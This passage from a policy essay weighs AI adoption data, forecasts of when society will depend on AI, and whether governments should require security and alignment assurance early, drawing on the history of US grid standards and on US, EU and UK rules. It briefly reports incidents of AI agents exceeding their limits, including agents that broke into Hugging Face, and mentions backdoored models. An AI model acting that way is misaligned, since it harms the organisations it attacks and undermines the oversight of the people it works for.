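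In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about "any" business function, which produced much higher figures, so the two series can't be joined. It changed the wording again in October 2026, when an executive order made it replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census data, includes these readings:

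| Two weeks ending | All employers | Health care and social assistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% | 18.1% |
| 25 January 2026 | 18.9% | 21.6% |
| 3 May 2026 | 19.5% | 20.2% |
| 26 July 2026 | 21.8% | 23.5% |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% | 27.6% |
| 1 November 2026 (reworded) | 25.0% | 25.3% |

The headline share gives every firm equal weight, regardless of size. In the Census paper, weighting firms by number of employees raised the figure for the winter of 2025–26 from 18 to 32 percent. Willison calculates that the share averaged 40.7 percent among businesses with at least 250 employees over the six surveys to 4 October.

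Surveys of executives find even higher rates of AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years.

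In surveys, many more organisations report using AI than integrating it deeply into their work. Fullstory reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, but only about two in ten were scaling up AI agents across the organisation. That share had risen from 27 to 40 percent in a year among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22 percent among smaller ones. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc, but full integration* (2026) reports that 86 percent used AI and 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations.

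One survey came closer to measuring dependence. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports that 78 percent of the small businesses using AI told the US Chamber of Commerce that limiting their access to AI would slow their growth. However, the Chamber lobbies for business, and slower growth is much less serious than severe harm.

AI use in health care has stayed slightly above the average, although nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. In finance and insurance, 33.9 percent of firms used AI this spring, according to Your AI Reference (2026), a secondary summary of the Census data. These figures can't be used to test the claim that adoption is slowest where errors do the most harm, because the claim is about dangerous tasks and the survey measures use by whole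 firms. It counts a clinic that drafts appointment reminders with AI the same as one that diagnoses patients with it. For power and water companies, the Australian interviews are more informative because they covered what staff used AI for.

### Extending the curve

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few non-users remain. If AI adoption follows this curve and *p* is the share of firms that use AI, then ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds, rises at a constant rate.

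If the share of firms using AI was 18 percent in November 2025 and 22 percent in July 2026, which is close to the Census figures, the log-odds rose from −1.52 to −1.27, or by 0.25 in eight months. An 80 percent share corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, a further rise of 2.65. At the same rate, that would take about seven years, so 80 percent of firms would use AI around 2033.

Small changes to the inputs move that date by years. Using the first and last readings before the October rewording, 17.3 and 24.6 percent, gives 2031. Using only the readings from mid-July to early October gives the start of 2030. The calculation also assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. Two points can't establish where the curve levels off, and if it leveled off at 60 percent, the share would never reach 80.

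Firms' expectations are a better guide for the next few months. TechInformed (2026) reports on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study that compared businesses' expectations of AI use with their actual use six months later. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. In 2023, they had expected use to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 percent. Even when such short-term forecasts are accurate, we can infer little from them about 2033.

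Even a perfect forecast of the share of firms using AI wouldn't be enough to predict when critical dependence will arise. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66 percent of users relied on AI only to assist with tasks, and that just 2 percent of firms had cut jobs because of it. Every firm could use AI in 2033 and still have people who know how to work without it. The country could also become dependent while most firms used no AI, if the few that run its payment networks and power grids could no longer operate them without it.

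### Forecasts that bear on dependence

The most specific public forecast comes from Gartner (2026), a consultancy, which predicted in February that by 2028 misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. Its example is a model that misreads demand on a power grid as instability and unnecessarily cuts off power to whole regions.

Gartner's announcement gives no probability or method, and it promotes a client report on the same risk. The forecast covers more than frontier models, since a specialised program that predicts electricity demand would count. If the forecast came true, it would support premise 1, that AI will hold roles in which failure is severe. It would support premise 2 only if operators couldn't run the grid without the model. Gartner recommends an override that lets authorised operators take control, and a grid company that had one and kept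 staff able to use it would depend less on the model.

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7 percent over the next three years. If they are right, most firms will still have nearly all their staff to fall back on in early 2029. But those staff may be out of practice, and a few critical teams could still have been cut deeply.

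Forecasts of AI's capabilities may also be more reliable than forecasts of its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, published predictions for the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. He is only one forecaster, but his record is a reason for caution about any date for dependence derived from a capability chart.

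### Observations that would tell the views apart

Supporters of these views have rarely said what would change their minds about dependence, so the tests below are inferences from their arguments.

| What to observe | What it would support |
| --- | --- |
| By about 2029, several large grid operators or hospital groups let frontier models act without approval in safety-critical work | The fast view |
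| The delay between a model passing realistic trials of a critical task and operators adopting it stays at ten years or more, however good models get | The slow view |
| Models match human experts by 2029 and work in some high-stakes roles, while productivity statistics barely change | Barak's view |
| Companies that report no AI use can't get urgent repairs from their suppliers during an AI outage | Unchosen dependence |

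More than one of these outcomes could happen, since armies may adopt AI quickly while hospitals adopt it slowly. The first two tests measure only adoption, so even a clear result from them would not show whether fallbacks still existed.

Outages and changes of supplier could serve as natural tests of fallbacks. The ten-hour ChatGPT failure of June 2025 is not known to have stopped any essential service. If a ten-hour failure of a major AI service in 2028 delays hospital treatment or stops payments, fallbacks have probably weakened. The Pentagon's seven months to replace Claude provide a similar baseline for changing suppliers. If another large organisation needs two years for the same kind of change, its supplier has become harder to remove.

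## Whether to require assurance before the dependence arrives

The main argument for acting early is that some protections take years to build. If a country learns from a serious outage that it can no longer manage without AI, it will be too late to start on them.

### The lead-time argument

As in premise 4, *T* is the number of years until dependence, and *L* is the number of years assurance takes to build. Work has to start within *T* − *L* years to finish in time. If *L* is larger than *T*, then even if work starts today, people will depend on a system nobody can vouch for during the *L* − *T* years before assurance is ready.

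Published figures for SL5, RAND's top security level, give a rough idea of *L*. One estimate is that the research would take about five years. The SL5 Task Force's target is 2028 or 2029, though chipmakers and builders could miss it. If *L* is five years, someone who expects grid companies to depend on AI in 2033 should want the research to start by 2028, while someone who expects this in 2055 could wait until 2050.

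Under the task force's plan, preparation takes years, but the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, wants activation to take only three to six months. Once the preparation is done, a government could wait for clear signs of dependence and still act in time, as long as the signs appear at least six months before the dependence does. Someone has to pay for the preparation, though, even if no company ever activates SL5.

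Nobody can do this calculation for alignment, because nobody knows how to reach a required number of nines. *L* could be three years or thirty. That uncertainty is a good reason to start the research now, but a poor basis for a legal deadline. If a law required seven nines by 2030 and nobody found a method, it would amount to a ban.

### What an early start is worth

Suppose that starting now costs a government $5 billion more than waiting, because some of the early work will turn out to be useless. The other figures are invented too:

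- There is a 30 percent chance that dependence comes before a late programme could finish, which would leave users exposed for four years.
- Each of those years brings a 1 percent chance of a failure that costs $500 billion.
- The protections would prevent half of such failures.

Given a 30 percent chance of early dependence, the expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 4 × 0.01 × 0.5 × $500 billion, or $3 billion, so the government should wait. If the chance is 60 percent, the expected cost rises to $6 billion and the government should start now.

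Most of the public argument is about that first figure, but it can rise only from 30 percent to 100. The yearly chance of a disastrous failure could easily be ten times lower than assumed or five times higher, which would put the cost of waiting at $0.3 billion or $15 billion. Nobody has measured this chance, though it decides the comparison. The two choices break even when it is about 1.7 percent.

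The result also depends on whether the government only develops the protections or also forbids the use of AI without them. If a ban delayed AI worth $100 billion a year by six months, acting early would cost $55 billion and would be justified only if the yearly chance of failure exceeded 18 percent. Someone could therefore reasonably support developing the protections but oppose the ban.

### The case for waiting

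Rules written early may address the wrong risk. In 2024, the most detailed proposals for securing frontier AI, such as RAND's security levels, dealt with the theft of model weights. Two years later, the best-documented incidents involved agents that exceeded their limits, and a law requiring RAND's levels would have done little to prevent those incidents.

Even some supporters of early action worry about this. Travis Rosiek, an executive at the data-security company Rubrik, argues in SC Media that the US government should designate AI as critical infrastructure now, but should not use the designation as a "regulatory hammer". He expects rigid checklists to become outdated immediately and would rather have companies prepare to recover from attacks. Rubrik sells recovery software, so he has an interest in that conclusion.

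Recovery works best when the damage is visible and reversible. Rosiek himself notes that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out 17,600 actions over about four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. A company could restore its files after such an attack, but it could not take back information the attackers had already read. It also could not start recovering from silent corruption until somebody noticed it.

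Early rules also favour large companies. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.25 percent of its revenue on compliance, while one with $100 million spends half. If smaller developers left the market as a result, more users would share the same few models, and rules meant to make AI dependable could make a country more vulnerable to failures that affect many users at once.

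Delay also has risks. Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, told the Pentagon's senior leaders and commanders to adopt AI quickly. In a sentence quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, he ranks the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect alignment. This argument is stronger for an army, which may have to fight an enemy that adopted AI sooner, than for most other users. A hospital that waits a year for better evidence, for example, loses some efficiency.

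But that sentence sets no limit on how imperfect the alignment may be. Speed is worth a lot when a model sorts satellite images that an analyst then checks, and much less when an error could start a war. An army also gains nothing by quickly adopting a model in which the enemy has planted a backdoor. Fast adoption can also slow later changes. The Pentagon needed seven months to replace Claude after a dispute over contract terms, and replacing it because of a dangerous flaw might have taken as long.

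### Learning from accidents

Barak's example of aviation suggests that assurance could be slow to build once it is needed. The fatality rate fell a hundredfold over 50 years, or 25 years for each extra nine of reliability. At that pace, going from three nines to seven would take a century. This isn't a forecast for AI, because developers can retrain a model in weeks, while a new aircraft takes years to design.

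Supporters of waiting can also cite aviation. Engineers made flying safer by investigating crashes while people went on flying, and no regulator in 1930 could have written today's rules. This worked because a crash is obvious and destroys one aircraft, and authorities can then ground others of the same type. But a fault in a shared AI model could reach every user on the same day, and if nobody noticed it, it might never be investigated.

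A government could meet some of the objections by basing the duty on an operator's dependence on AI instead of on a date. It could use the yearly drills described earlier to decide which operators the duty covers. An operator that passed would have to do little else, while one that failed would have to rebuild its fallback or produce strong evidence about the model. This rule would place little or no burden on most users of AI.

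### How the American grid got binding standards

The American power industry relied on voluntary standards for almost four decades. After a blackout in November 1965 cut power to about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada, utilities founded the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC) in 1968. NERC wrote rules for running the grid but couldn't fine companies that broke them. Advisers to the Department of Energy recommended binding standards in 1998, but Congress did not enact them.

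On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost power. Power lines in Ohio had sagged into overgrown trees, and a software fault had disabled the local utility's alarms, so its operators didn't realise how serious the problem was. American and Canadian investigators found that companies had violated NERC's voluntary standards. Their first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties.

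Congress authorized mandatory reliability standards for the power grid in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission put NERC in charge of the standards in 2006, and the first 83 became binding on 18 June 2007. A company that broke one could be fined up to $1 million a day.

Binding rules came less than four years after the blackout, largely because NERC had been writing standards since 1968. AI has only drafts and company policies, so a government that began after a disaster would probably need longer. This history is a good argument for writing standards early, even if they stay voluntary at first. It also suggests that a government that promises to act when harms appear may ignore small ones.

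The violations make it plausible that binding rules would have prevented the 2003 blackout, but the case doesn't show that they would have. It also doesn't prove that waiting was a mistake, since Americans had mostly reliable electricity for decades under the voluntary system. Blackouts continued after the rules became binding. In February 2021, a winter storm shut down power plants in Texas and more than 200 people died. After a freeze in 2011, federal investigators had recommended better protection against cold, but no binding standard required it.

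### The American debate over designation

In the United States, the proposal closest to becoming a formal duty is to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the President to name a lead agency that would develop security and resilience standards and identify the most important companies. AI companies would also have to report serious cyber incidents. Designation would do little for alignment. The group separately asks Congress for power to set security baselines, which suggests that designation alone wouldn't make the standards enforceable.

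Hayden and Kolasky, the former officials who expect the government to cover frontier AI eventually, doubt that a new sector would be easy to set up or run. Hayden told Johnson to expect agencies to fight over the lead role, and the Commerce and Treasury departments have lately had more influence on AI policy than the Department of Homeland Security. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, objects to the whole approach, calling existing critical infrastructure policy "simply unfit for any AI regulatory task", partly because almost anything can qualify as critical infrastructure.

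CISA, the agency that the group wants in charge, isn't keen on the idea. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, sees AI as something derived from critical infrastructure, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. He said that what goes into AI, such as data centres and communications, is "probably critical". But electricity is also derived from other infrastructure, including gas pipelines, and is still critical. Whether a product is critical depends on who relies on it. Andersen makes a better point when he says that CISA wants to concentrate on the particular systems whose loss would do most harm. A few AI services could be on such a list without a new sector.

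CISA may also lack the staff. It was making nearly 200 job offers in June as new AI security mandates arrived, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026). But the administration's budget proposal for 2027 would eliminate about 867 positions and cut $385 million. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats, Jan. 6* reports that the nominee to run the agency declined to say at his confirmation hearing in November whether he would ask for more.

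The government does not appear to have designated AI since the group published its proposal in August. In a joint statement on 2 December, three federal agencies still named AI developers separately from critical infrastructure providers, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

### Other American measures

AI companies may have reporting duties even without a designation. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. In *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*, Brown, Brown and White (2026) expected the final rules this autumn. A company's duties will probably depend on whether it belongs to one of the 16 existing sectors, and an AI developer might count as part of information technology. These reports would come after an incident, so they would help others prepare but would not be assurance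 in themselves.

Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed in June 2026, speeds up the move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. It protects AI services' communications along with everyone else's, but it doesn't address whether a model is secure or aligned.

In September, the White House published another executive order and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised this as working with the industry instead of regulating it. The accord is voluntary, but it covers alignment. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on milestones with officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to hire an external auditor and announce how they will monitor their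 models' alignment by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

This arrangement resembles the American grid before 2003, when the industry wrote its own rules and nobody could punish a violation. An auditor strengthens the arrangement somewhat, provided outsiders can see the findings.

Congress may go further. Democrats won both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the proposed FRONTIER Act. The new version would expand safety incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. These duties would depend on how a company develops AI, even if no hospital or power company relied on it.

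### European and British duties

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring assurance in advance. It classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. A model that only advises a grid operator may fall outside the definition.

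Since August 2025, the Act has applied separate rules to the most capable general-purpose models. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The accompanying voluntary code of practice lists loss of human control as one of those risks. This is the closest any of these laws comes to a duty on alignment, but it sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't require more evidence as dependence grows.

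Financial regulators have gone furthest in regulating suppliers on the grounds that others depend on them. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, supervisors decide which technology suppliers are critical to finance. They consider how a supplier's failure would affect financial stability, how important its customers are, and how hard it would be to replace. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate critical suppliers, which must then test whether they could withstand severe disruption.

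Both financial regimes could cover an AI developer once enough banks relied on it. Their requirements are mainly about keeping services running and secure, so a model that ran without interruption could meet most of them even if it broke a bank's lending rules unnoticed.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Security | Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US designation of AI | Apparently not made | Would cover it | Barely |
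| US cyber incident reporting | Final rules due in autumn 2026 | Yes, after an incident | No |
| Executive Order 14412 | In force | Only encryption | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Not its main subject | Yes, to the companies' own standards |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Postponed to December 2027 or later | Yes | Partly, through robustness and human oversight |
| EU duties for the most capable models | In force | Yes | Partly, as a risk to assess and reduce |
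| EU and UK rules on financial suppliers | In force for designated companies | Yes | No |
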